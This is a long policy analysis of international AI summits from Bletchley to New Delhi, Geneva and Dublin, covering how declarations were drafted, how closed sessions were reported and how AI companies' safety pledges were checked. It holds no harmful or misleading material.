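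The Paris leak therefore looks more like a result of trouble in the negotiations than its cause. People who are content with a text have little reason to send it to a journalist, so leaks should be more common in negotiations that are already going badly, which would make leaks look more destructive than they are.

A leak might still do less visible harm by making compromise harder. France might have been willing to drop a phrase to win over the Americans, but once everyone could compare versions, dropping it would have been a public retreat. No published evidence shows that this happened, and the timetable left little time for it.

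The leak of the Copenhagen draft in 2009 did more damage because it revealed that the hosts had shown the draft only to a chosen few. A host can't prevent every leak when dozens of governments have the text, but if it sends every delegation the same version on the same day, the contents of a leaked draft won't surprise any of them.

### Do more endorsers mean weaker words?

The table below gives the number of undertakings in three of the texts. An undertaking is a passage, other than a closing courtesy, in which the endorsers state what they will do after the summit. It is specific if it names something whose existence an outsider could check. Another reader's counts might differ by one or two.

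| | Bletchley | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries on the published list | 28 | 57 | 87 |
| Undertakings | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Specific undertakings | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses of "risk" or "risks" | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses of "safety" | 12 | 4 | 0 |

At Bletchley, governments made specific commitments to build risk-based policies, including tools for safety testing, and to support an international network for research on frontier AI safety. In Paris, they promised to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel, as they had already agreed to do at the UN. In New Delhi, they said only that they would work to foster a shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity.

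The copy of the New Delhi Declaration published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade never mentions risk or safety. It refers instead to "secure" and "trustworthy" AI, and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It names ten products, including a charter, two playbooks and a network of scientific institutions, but governments only "take note" of most of them and "recognize" the others. In diplomatic language, taking note of something means acknowledging that it exists.

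There is a simple reason to expect this pattern. Suppose each government has a 95% chance of accepting a particular demanding sentence, and that the governments decide independently. The chance that all of them accept it is then

0.95^n, where n is the number of governments.

If each government independently had a 95% chance of accepting a draft declaration, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 60% with 10 governments, 24% with 28, and 1% with 88. Real governments often follow their allies, so the chance would still fall as more governments took part, but less steeply.

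By the same calculation, about 84 of the 88 governments would accept the sentence, so a host willing to go without four signatures could keep it. The host would drop it only to get every government to sign. France accepted missing signatures in Paris, while India avoided them in New Delhi. France lost a lot by this, though, because the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, did not sign. A pledge on frontier AI that 84 governments endorse without the United States may achieve less than a weaker one with US support.

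The Seoul summit is an exception to the pattern of larger groups agreeing weaker texts. On the same two days, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to the work on thresholds, while the ten leaders and the EU endorsed a more general text. The hosts' different aims and the change of American government also help explain the contrast between Bletchley and New Delhi. Having more endorsers probably does weaken a text, but by less than the table suggests.

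One way around the problem is to have two texts. Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) suggested in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the summits be split into two tracks. A small group of countries with advanced AI and the leading companies would handle governance of the most capable systems, and political declarations would concentrate on that work. A much larger group would discuss how AI could serve the public interest. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) renewed the proposal after the New Delhi summit in a paper of the same title, arguing that wider public engagement should not displace sustained work on frontier AI.

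Velasco, Martinet and colleagues acknowledge that the split may create artificial divisions within AI governance. The split also raises a question of legitimacy, since people in countries outside the core group would live with the group's decisions. The memo proposes regular contact with the United Nations to address this. Two tracks would not have saved the Paris statement, because the United States would be in any core group. They would help most when the main powers agree on something that the wider membership does not. That was roughly the position on the second day at Bletchley, except that China was missing.

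### What a refusal tells the public

Many people would rather see an honest refusal than a consensus that means nothing. How much either of them reveals depends on the text.

A government's decision to endorse or refuse a declaration reveals more about its views when the text is precise. Suppose that 50 of 100 governments want compulsory testing of AI models and 50 do not. If all 100 endorse a vague text, their endorsements don't show which of them want testing. Now suppose the text requires testing, and 40 of the governments that want it endorse, along with 5 that do not. Then a government that endorsed has an 89% chance of wanting testing, and one that refused has an 18% chance.

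The Paris statement was vague, so a refusal to sign it was hard to interpret. The American and British governments both refused but gave different reasons. Without Britain's short explanation, outsiders would probably have concluded that it was simply following Washington. Some concluded that anyway, and the published reason doesn't rule it out.

China's reasons for refusing in 2024 were even less clear. The military AI text in Seoul called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and many observers thought China objected to this. But two months later Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in a meeting with Joe Biden. China may have objected to some other passage, or to accepting the principle in a forum that American allies were running.

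A host should therefore encourage governments that decline to endorse the declaration to publish a sentence or two explaining why. Governments that endorse a vague text should do the same, because the American and European accounts of the New Delhi Declaration were more revealing than the Declaration itself.

### Signs of trouble, and what a host can do

The earliest warning that a government may refuse to sign is usually an objection to the subject of the text, which new wording cannot resolve. A government that dislikes the word "sustainable" in one paragraph can accept a substitute, but late edits will not help when the word is in the title and an entire section deals with it, as in Paris. A host that needs a new government's support should ask it about the outline before drafting. France had little chance to do this because the Trump administration took office only three weeks before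 the summit.

Delays in approval are another sign that a government may not endorse the declaration, although they can have innocent causes. The government may miss a deadline, ask for more time without sending comments, or say that its minister still has to look at the text. The host can ask which sentence is causing the delay. If the answer is vague, the government is probably deciding whether to endorse at all, and rewriting the text will waste time.

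A reservation about missing information is also a bad sign. Italy approved the Paris text but would not commit to the Public Interest AI Platform without knowing more. Nine governments had agreed to found the platform, and listing them in a footnote was a good solution. It allowed the others to endorse the whole statement without joining, and showed readers which governments had promised something.

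The host could use the same device for a stricter promise by a smaller group, printing it as an annex with its own list of names. For smaller objections, the host could follow the EU's practice of letting a member state attach a statement to its vote. Publishing such statements next to the Declaration would keep the objecting government on the Declaration's list and let readers see what it did not accept.

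When a deadlock persists, the host has to decide whether to weaken the disputed sentence or go without the objecting government's signature. It helps to decide beforehand which parts of the text matter more than a full list of signatories, because on the last night everyone in the room will want a deal. If too many governments are unwilling to sign, a chair's summary that records the disagreement is better than a Declaration with no substance.

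The wording should be final about a week before the leaders arrive, and the host should publish it on the first day with the names of the governments that have joined so far. Governments that need more time can join later, as several did after New Delhi. Most reporters are present on the first day, so the host should not delay a finished text to collect more names.

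## Running closed sessions and reporting on them

Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, in its programme of 16 October, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government promised to publish the conclusions of every roundtable held on the first day. Participants who read the programme knew in advance that outsiders would see some account of the discussion.

### Eight roundtables at Bletchley Park

On 1 November the guests held two rounds of four roundtables. The first round covered misuse, sudden jumps in capability, loss of control and harm to society. The second covered what AI developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. *AI Safety Summit*, from the British technology news site UKTN, puts the number of guests at around 100, so each table would have had about 25 people if everyone took part.

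Britain gave only two of the eight chairs to its own officials, the technology secretary Michelle Donelan and the chief scientific adviser Angela McLean. Ministers from Canada and Singapore chaired two more. The other four went to people from universities, research institutes and non-profits, including Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

The organisers kept reporters in a media centre in another building. They warned that security staff or police might challenge anyone who left it without permission and a government chaperone. One prominent journalist compared the arrangements to an event run by the Chinese state. Reporters got a few short interviews and some off-the-record question sessions. At the end of the day the chairs described their discussions in a livestream, and Britain published written summaries the same day.

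### The pause that reached the summaries

Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the table on loss of control. According to the summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), current systems are relatively easy to control and pose no existential risk, but there is too little evidence to rule out such a risk from future ones. The published points also include greater restrictions on frontier AI development, "or potentially even a pause" in some aspects of it, while work on safety continues.

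The Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government, contains nothing like this. It does not use the words "pause" or "restriction". In the closest passage, governments resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks.

The timing of the Declaration doesn't support the conclusion that governments would discuss a pause in private but refused to sign up to one. Britain announced the Declaration on the day the roundtables met, after weeks of drafting, so nothing said at Teo's table was likely to change it. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is a fairer test because Britain wrote it after both days of talks. It lists eight "more ambitious" subjects for later summits, including a rule that developers must prove a model safe before releasing it and government testing early in a model's training, but a pause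 is not among them.

Off switches are a similar case. The scientists at McLean's table wanted "non-removable off switches", without limiting them to particular uses. The summary of the whole summit mentions off switches only for AI in critical infrastructure and similar settings. Different people may have raised the two points, but anyone who read only the summit summary would have missed the bolder one.

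The summaries also don't show how much support the pause had. "It may be suitable" could mean that one person suggested it or that the whole table agreed. Britain had discussed the points with each chair, but there is no sign that anyone else at the tables checked them.

Anonymity probably mattered more to ministers than to companies. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection AI, told a press conference at the summit that a pause was wrong for now but would need serious thought within about five years. "I don't rule it out," he said, according to TIME's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023). A minister who said the same in public would have been announcing a change in national policy.

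### What participants said outside

Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, gave reporters a much livelier account than the summaries did. In Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit*, she describes companies admitting that they did not know exactly what their products were doing. She said the safety policies they presented sounded very nice but were "a bit like school kids marking their own homework". She came away convinced that governments had to regulate as fast as they could.

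Donelan's table on developers' responsibilities discussed the same issues. According to its summary, companies were making "significant progress" on safety policies that needed to develop further, in months rather than years. Both accounts may be accurate, but the official one omits an argument that alarmed van Huffelen. In her account, companies wanted more time for testing before regulation and also wanted to release their products, arguing that only ordinary users could test them properly.

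Van Huffelen named no company, so no firm could complain of being exposed. The public could compare two accounts only because a participant chose to talk to the press, and a government that was happy with the companies had less reason to do so. Reporters in a separate building depend on participants like this, who are usually either pleased with the event or angry about it.

### The smaller meeting on the second day

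On 2 November Rishi Sunak chaired two sessions for a small group, one on international priorities for the next five years and one with the leading AI companies. Japan, South Korea and Singapore were due to join by video, The National (2023) reported. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's account of the outcome, names the ten countries, the EU and the ten companies that accepted the plan, and sets out what "the participants acknowledged" about testing new models. Britain presumably asked everyone on the list before publishing their names beside those statements. The account does not mention any objections or rejected ideas.

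The reports of three other roundtables that day were the blandest of the summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summaries for 2 November, published a day later, mention AI's help with translation, tackling fraud and climate change. The most pointed passage is about deepfakes in the coming year's elections. British ministers chaired all three roundtables, whereas outsiders had chaired most of those on the first day. The guests were also more senior, so the choice of chairs may not be why the reports were bland.

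It is unclear whether China joined the leaders' meeting. China was not on Britain's list of participants, and its vice-minister of science, Wu Zhaohui, was not in the group photograph. The next day China's science ministry said Wu had attended a top-level ministerial meeting on the second day, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). Reuters took this to be the leaders' meeting. But Donelan was due to meet ministers in parallel, and Wu may have been in one of the other roundtables, whose summaries name only the chairs. A host that names the participants in only some sessions should expect guests to disclose their own attendance at the others.

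Being admitted to one closed session doesn't let a guest see the others. Vidushi Marda of the non-profit REAL ML, a delegate, told TIME that most of the consequential decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room".

### Seoul, Paris, New Delhi and Dublin

The leaders' session of the Seoul summit in May 2024 was held online from 8:30 to 10:12 in the evening, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime Minister Kishida’s Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders’ Session*. Ten governments (counting the EU), the UN, the OECD and eleven companies took part. If each of these 23 participants had spoken once, with no replies, they would have had less than four and a half minutes each. According to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) programme, participants were to report on how they were fulfilling the Bletchley commitments. The hosts could have broadcast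 such a series of statements without losing much.

Participants reported mostly on themselves. Japan's readout mostly summarizes its prime minister's own video message. Samsung and Naver, two Korean companies, told the press what their chiefs had said, as in Daum News' *Global leaders vow to promote safe, inclusive AI at Seoul summit* (2024). Even the Associated Press's photographs came from the South Korean presidential office, according to the captions in BTA's *South Korea AI Summit* (2024). Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* reports that leaders and chief executives "brainstormed" ways to limit AI's risks, but it would have been hard for anyone taking part by video message to join in. The accounts also disagree about whether Australia's leader attended. The Daum News report lists Australia's leader among those present, while Japan's ministry says Australia joined only the final text.

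The ministers met in person the next day, with about 30 countries represented. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), South Korea ran a public-facing AI Global Forum at the same place on the same day.

Much of the closed discussion for the Paris summit took place beforehand, in the working group on governance. Its Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, reported on it in a joint statement. Because two governments were responsible for the account, neither could easily slant it in its own favour. But a single statement covering seven months of talks cannot show who changed their minds, or why.

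In New Delhi, the leaders' presence disrupted the summit for other attendees. According to Nolan (2026), in *Inside India's AI Impact Summit*, exhibitors said organisers threw them out at around midday on the first day for a visit by Narendra Modi, and the gates stayed shut to attendees until about six. Police closed roads for official convoys. After 45 minutes at a roadblock, Yoshua Bengio, the scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, spoke about the report to an audience at the Canadian embassy over a blurry video link. He reached the prime minister's dinner that evening, but Sara Hooker, a chief executive who was also invited, missed it after four hours in traffic. The host could have avoided much of this by holding the leaders' meetings at a separate site or on a day when the fair was closed.

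The EU's 27 leaders held their first dedicated discussion of AI at an informal meeting in Dublin on 13 November 2026. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that two outsiders were to brief them: Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned about the technology's dangers. Inviting two people who are likely to disagree is an easy way to improve a closed session, since leaders can question both without an audience.

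Outsiders learned about the day from separate statements. António Costa, the president of the European Council, spoke about faster adoption and fewer dependencies and said the leaders would return to AI in February 2027. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave investment figures, and Emmanuel Macron posted on X. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports all three statements but not what Hinton or Mensch told the leaders. It also doesn't mention the dispute between member states over competitiveness spending that Stanciuc blames for holding up the EU's planned AI data centres. Each speaker described a part of the meeting that suited them, and there was no chair's account of the disagreement.

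### An open meeting in Geneva

By contrast, United Nations members created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 for "open, transparent and inclusive discussions". Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of each Dialogue.

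The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency, announced that events would be livestreamed on UN Web TV. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) includes almost 20 hours of sessions, with two thematic discussions running at the same time on both days.

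The UN also put machine-made transcripts online and labelled them as unofficial. They contain mistakes, and in the transcript of the session on safe AI, the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, the Japanese official Yoichi Iida's name appears in three other forms within a few minutes. Still, the transcripts show what each speaker proposed, which is far more than outsiders have from any closed session at an AI summit.

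The format left little time for discussion. The moderator of that session had 25 minutes for five panellists and limited each presentation to three minutes. Speakers were not always guarded, though. Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys said the company had tried and failed to use AI to match up the rules of different countries. The EU's AI Act and an international standard both require "transparency", for example, but one means keeping evidence such as system logs and the other means being able to explain the model. An engineer can admit that kind of failure in public without much risk, but an executive would be less likely to describe a dangerous failure in a product on sale.

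At a press event, Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, thanked the co-chairs for almost a year of work "behind the scenes, as always, more important than what you see afterwards on stage" (United Nations, *Media stakeout*, transcript, 2026). The UN had opened the meeting, but much of the preparation took place elsewhere.

The co-chairs' summary was slow to appear. CADE, a project that supports civil society groups, titled its announcement *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs found "emerging convergence" in four areas. Roughly, these are that AI is promising if people manage its risks, that poorer countries need more capacity, that human rights and children need protection, and that nobody can govern AI alone. In the fourth area, the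 co-chairs call for "interoperable approaches". On the webcast, Costa Rica's representative had asked for shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports before the 2027 meeting. Anyone who wants to know what governments proposed still has to watch the webcast.

Common positions have a separate, slower process. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, which meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will consult governments on "common understandings". The first Dialogue's co-chairs could therefore describe the discussion without asking 163 delegations to approve their account.

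### Six ways to report a session

| Method, from least to most open | What speakers tend to hold back | Who controls the account | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing published | Very little, if they trust the others | Whoever talks to the press first | Rumours, and no record when memories differ |
| Chatham House Rule | Facts that would identify them | Every participant | Outsiders guess the speaker |
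| Chair's summary | Little, if they trust the chair | The chair | One person's idea looks like everyone's, or disappears |
| Agreed minutes | Ideas they have not cleared at home | All participants, each with a veto | Slow and bland |
| Delayed transcript | Remarks that could hurt them years later | Nobody, once the recording exists | Comes too late to be useful, or leaks early |
| Webcast | Concessions, doubts and unfinished ideas | Nobody, though editors choose the clips | The real talks move elsewhere |

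Publishing nothing works best for small groups whose members will see the results for themselves. It failed badly at Camp David in 1978, when Carter and Begin disagreed afterwards about what Begin had promised on Israeli settlements.

The Chatham House Rule gives less protection than people expect when the group is small and its membership is known. Britain named the ten companies at its second-day session on testing, and only one of them, Mistral AI, is French, so quoting "a French developer" from that meeting would identify Mistral. In a group of 25 with ten company executives, "a company executive" leaves ten candidates, and adding "from a firm that has never published a safety policy" may leave one. Participants should leave out details that help identify a speaker, even if the Rule technically lets them repeat everything.

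Some organisers describe their guests without naming them. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), a summary of a two-hour meeting of diplomats and experts in New York, opens by listing the types of people who came. The ITU instead put the names of the 200 guests it invited to a lunch at a 2025 Geneva meeting online, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025). With a guest list, reporters know whom to ask and can see which interests were missing, though not what anyone said.

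A chair's summary is the best of these methods for most closed sessions at AI summits, because it can include an idea that no government is ready to put its name to, such as the pause discussed at Bletchley. But chairs have their own interests. Cuéllar (2023), who chaired the table on international cooperation, wrote a week later that British officials had "engineered a major diplomatic breakthrough". That may be right, but someone who thinks so is unlikely to have written the most critical summary. The host's interests can also affect a summary. Britain acknowledged that its summary of the whole summit included points that were priorities for the UK "beyond its role as Chair", and it mixed them in with the account of the discussion.

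The wording is another weakness. The British summary attributed some ideas to "multiple participants" and some to "several attendees", and introduced others with "it was suggested". Readers can guess that the first phrase meant more support than the last, but Britain never defined the terms. "It was suggested" would be accurate whether three people at a table of 25 favoured a pause or 22 did. The chair could agree beforehand that "a few" means up to a quarter of those present, "many" means at least half and "most" means at least three-quarters, and could count hands without recording names.

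Agreed minutes keep a biased chair from slanting the record by giving every participant a veto. But if minutes have 30 sentences and each of 25 participants strikes out a different one, only five remain, usually on points everyone already agreed on before the meeting. Agreed minutes are therefore worth the effort mainly for a short list of promises, where a later dispute about the exact words would be damaging. The statement on testing at Bletchley worked roughly in this way.

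No AI summit seems to have arranged to publish transcripts of its closed sessions after a delay. If Bletchley had adopted the US Federal Reserve's five-year delay, transcripts of its roundtables would become public in November 2028. Most of the ministers would have left their posts by then, so they would be fairly relaxed about publication. But the companies would still exist, and an admission that they did not understand their own products might be used against them in court. A one-year delay would be more useful to the next host but would make everyone more cautious. Even the Fed's five-year delay made junior members of its committee less willing to disagree with the chairman.

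A webcast suits any session that has no good reason to be closed, such as the leaders' session at Seoul. Before webcasting any other session, the host has to consider that the difficult conversation is likely to move to a dinner or a corridor, where nobody will report on it.

### Setting the terms before the doors close

The invitation should include the reporting method, the author of the account and its publication date. Britain included most of this in its programme.

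The size of the group matters as much as the rule. In a 90-minute session, 25 people have under four minutes each, while 12 people have seven and a half, which is enough time to answer one another. If a host has to invite 25, it can split them into two tables that discuss the same question and publish both summaries. Differences between the summaries would show how much depended on the chair.

Ten minutes before the end, the chair should read out the main points, including any disagreement, and let people correct them. This catches mistakes without giving anyone a veto over the text. A note-taker from outside the host government can then finish the summary that evening. If the host wants to add its own priorities, it should put them in a separate document.

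Participants should be free to describe their own position to reporters afterwards, and to criticise the summary. The host can provide a place in the same building for this, with a fixed time for the chairs to take questions. At Bletchley the chairs had a livestream and the reporters had a media centre, but reporters can't use a livestream to ask a chair how many participants wanted a pause.

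## Announcing company commitments and checking them afterwards

A company gets publicity for a summit pledge on the day it is announced, but evidence of whether the company kept it takes months to appear, and whether the pledge binds the company depends on what happens in that time.

### Bletchley: testing before release

The main company promise of the Bletchley summit was stronger in the British government's own statements than in the text that listed the companies' names. In that text, which the participants accepted on 2 November 2023, governments and companies "recognised the importance" of working together to test new AI models, according to the UK government. The text does not commit any company to hand over a model. In his closing speech that day, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called this a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release. A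 week later, UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) recorded ministers' claim that the companies had agreed to support independent testing of their next models.

Some companies had promised more outside the text. TIME pointed out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already agreed in June 2023 to give Britain "early or priority access", and that Sunak did not explain what the summit added. He also did not say whether testers would get a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or could only send it questions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as having promised pre-release access before the summit.

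On 5 February 2024, Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) reported that it had begun testing models before release. In late April, Politico reported that three of the four companies had not yet provided pre-release access, according to Computer Weekly. Both reports can be true, since the institute needed only one cooperative company to begin. Outsiders could not check, because the agreed text did not define access, set a date for it or make anyone responsible for reporting on it.

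Access widened in May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government's testing centre examine their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their older agreements with it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre had completed more than 40 assessments by then. IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI would also give access to the British institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute.

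Four months later the British arrangement nearly broke down. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The White House had reportedly asked the companies to withhold them from British testers until the US had reviewed them. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, then confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

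The American request did not obviously breach the Bletchley text, which makes each government responsible for testing models developed in its own country and has it work with others "as appropriate". Britain had relied on foreign companies to keep a promise that their own government could suspend. A host in the same position needs written agreement from the company's home government as well as from the company.

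### Seoul: sixteen companies and a deadline

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced in Seoul in May 2024, were much easier to check. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised that by the Paris summit of February 2025 they would each publish a safety framework explaining how they would manage severe risks. According to AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risk below them. Companies could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, and could change their approach if they publicly explained why.

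METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracked what the companies published in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In an early 2025 version, ten of the sixteen companies had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. xAI's was only a draft, and the file name of the copy METR linked to is dated ten days after the summit opened, so nine is the safer count of companies that finished on time. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

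A later version of METR's list adds Nvidia, one of four companies that joined after Seoul, and no longer labels xAI's framework a draft. The list still includes no severe-risk framework for any of the six original signatories that missed the deadline.

The companies had promised to do more than publish a document. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks available in March 2025, including those from Nvidia and the start-up Magic, which had both joined late.

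| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Provision for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Safeguards on released models | 11 |
| Internal or external oversight | 10 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping a release | 8 |
| Conditions for stopping development | 7 |

A provision allowing the company to change its framework was the only element that all twelve companies included. Six frameworks had the thresholds and both kinds of stopping condition, all from original signatories: Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

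The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the sixteen companies and also found that six had met every part of the promise. They weren't the same six, though, because it listed Meta among the companies that fell short. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-, and six companies got an F. Careful reviewers can therefore agree on how many companies kept the promise but disagree about a particular one, which gives that company an easy reply to bad publicity.

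Grades also go out of date when companies revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's framework numbered 3.0 to 3.4, the first from February 2026, and two earlier revisions from 2025. Anyone checking whether Anthropic is keeping its Seoul promise has to choose which version to assess and find out whether each change came with the public explanation the promise requires.

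### Did Google break its promise?

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. It published a short card on 16 April and a 17-page account of specific tests on 28 April. On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments.

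Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. TIME reports that a Google product director had earlier defended the missing model card by calling the release "experimental", although the company had already opened the model to hundreds of millions of free users. The parliamentarians also objected that Google wouldn't say whether the British institute had tested the model. Google then told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute, but only after the release, and named three other outside testers.

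The complaint is stronger when judged by the promise's purpose than by its wording. In Seoul, companies promised to "publicly report" what their models could do and to explain how outsiders were involved in assessing risks, "if at all", but they set no deadline for either. Google could therefore publish five weeks late, identify its testers five months late, and still claim to have complied. The complaint better fits an older pledge to the White House, in which Google promised reports on all major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Fortune (2025) concluded in April that Google had broken that pledge.

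Other companies also published safety reports late or not at all. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying that the model was "not a frontier model". This defence has merit because the Seoul text covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool, and by late August xAI had published none for Grok 4, released in July.

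The parliamentarians asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish reports on a fixed timetable, and to name outside testers with the dates of their tests. A summit host could include these terms in the original pledge, while companies still want to appear on stage.

### New Delhi and the Paris Call

The frontier AI commitments that companies announced in New Delhi concern different subjects. Companies promised to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills by sharing anonymised findings about how people use AI. They also promised to do more to test their models across languages and cultures. Neither promise would require a company to hold back a model. Outsiders can see whether a company has published usage figures, but they cannot easily judge whether it is doing more testing unless someone records how many languages it tested at the start. The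 Geneva summit in June 2027 is the natural occasion to ask companies whether they have kept these promises.

In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, which has no deadlines. It is too recent for anyone to have measured compliance.

### The best measurement so far

The most detailed check of company pledges covers those made to the White House from July 2023 onwards. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, studied sixteen companies, nine of which also signed in Seoul. They divided eight broad commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had an internal team attacking its own models to find weaknesses. They used only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, and the whole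 team settled disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
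| Sharing information | 53% |
| Testing models by attacking them | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The top score overstates how well the companies did, because those that make no audio or image models got full marks even though they had nothing to label. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the American testing institute.

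The abstract gives 17% for weight security, but this figure depends on how Palantir is scored. The text lists Palantir among eleven companies with a score of zero, while the detailed tables give it 100%. Palantir's overall result is 37% or 47% depending on which score is used, but the average overall result for all sixteen companies hardly changes.

A low score can mean that a company kept a promise without publishing evidence. This is quite likely for security, where publishing too much would help thieves. The two researchers also disagreed at first on 117 of the 480 scores, about a quarter, mostly because the commitments were vague. For example, it was unclear what would satisfy a promise to "protect children". The researchers gave Meta the point for working with child-protection groups, even though its encrypted messaging prevents the detection of abuse.

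The scores also cannot show whether the pledges changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safe AI development, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies, but these six may already have been doing more of the promised work. Companies that signed in the first round also did better than those that signed two months later, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers found it easier to promise what they were already doing.

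### What the G7 and G20 scores add

Researchers and students at the University of Toronto have scored G7 governments on keeping their summit promises since the 1990s, and G20 governments since 2008. They choose a set of commitments from each summit and give each government +1 for keeping a promise, 0 for partly keeping it and −1 for not keeping it or doing the opposite. They then convert the average to a percentage, so an average of 0 becomes 50%. Scores have averaged roughly 75% for the G7 and a little less for the G20.

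That looks much better than the 53% for AI companies, but the scales differ. Suppose a signatory makes 30 promises, keeps 10, partly keeps 12 and ignores 8. Its Toronto score is

(10 − 8) / 30 ≈ 0.07, which converts to 53%.

A yes-or-no scorer who counts only fully kept promises would give the same record 33%, and one who counts any useful step would give it 73%. Wang and colleagues took the more generous approach with vague commitments. Comparisons between companies scored by the same people are fairly reliable, but a comparison between companies and G7 governments means very little.

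The Toronto method also cannot show whether a promise caused the action that followed. Governments often promise what they already intend to do, so a high score may reflect modest promises. A host can learn more from the routine. The researchers apply the same scale every year and publish their final report just before the next summit, when journalists are looking for questions to ask leaders.

### A handle for critics, or early credit?

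Supporters of voluntary pledges argue that they let people hold companies to their word. The 60 parliamentarians could accuse Google of a breach only because it had signed a pledge, and their complaint drew out facts that the company had not disclosed. The Seoul deadline also seems to have led companies to write frameworks. METR had three to compare in 2024 and twelve by March 2025. The date in the file name of Amazon's framework suggests that the company finished it the day before the Paris summit opened.

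Pledges may also help people inside the companies. Velasco and colleagues wrote in their 2025 memo that the summits had strengthened internal safety teams, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had built on the commitments. The claim about safety teams is plausible, because a manager can use a deadline to ask for staff. But the memo offers little evidence for it, and two of its co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, whose parent company signed the commitments. If the EU's code did build on the commitments, they helped rule-making there.

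Critics argue that companies get immediate credit for their commitments and use it to delay legislation. Jimmy Pham, who runs the Midas Project's programme, warned against letting companies gain the "reputational benefits of safety promises" without keeping those promises. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for regulation. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul pledge when it was announced but said regulation would have to accompany it.

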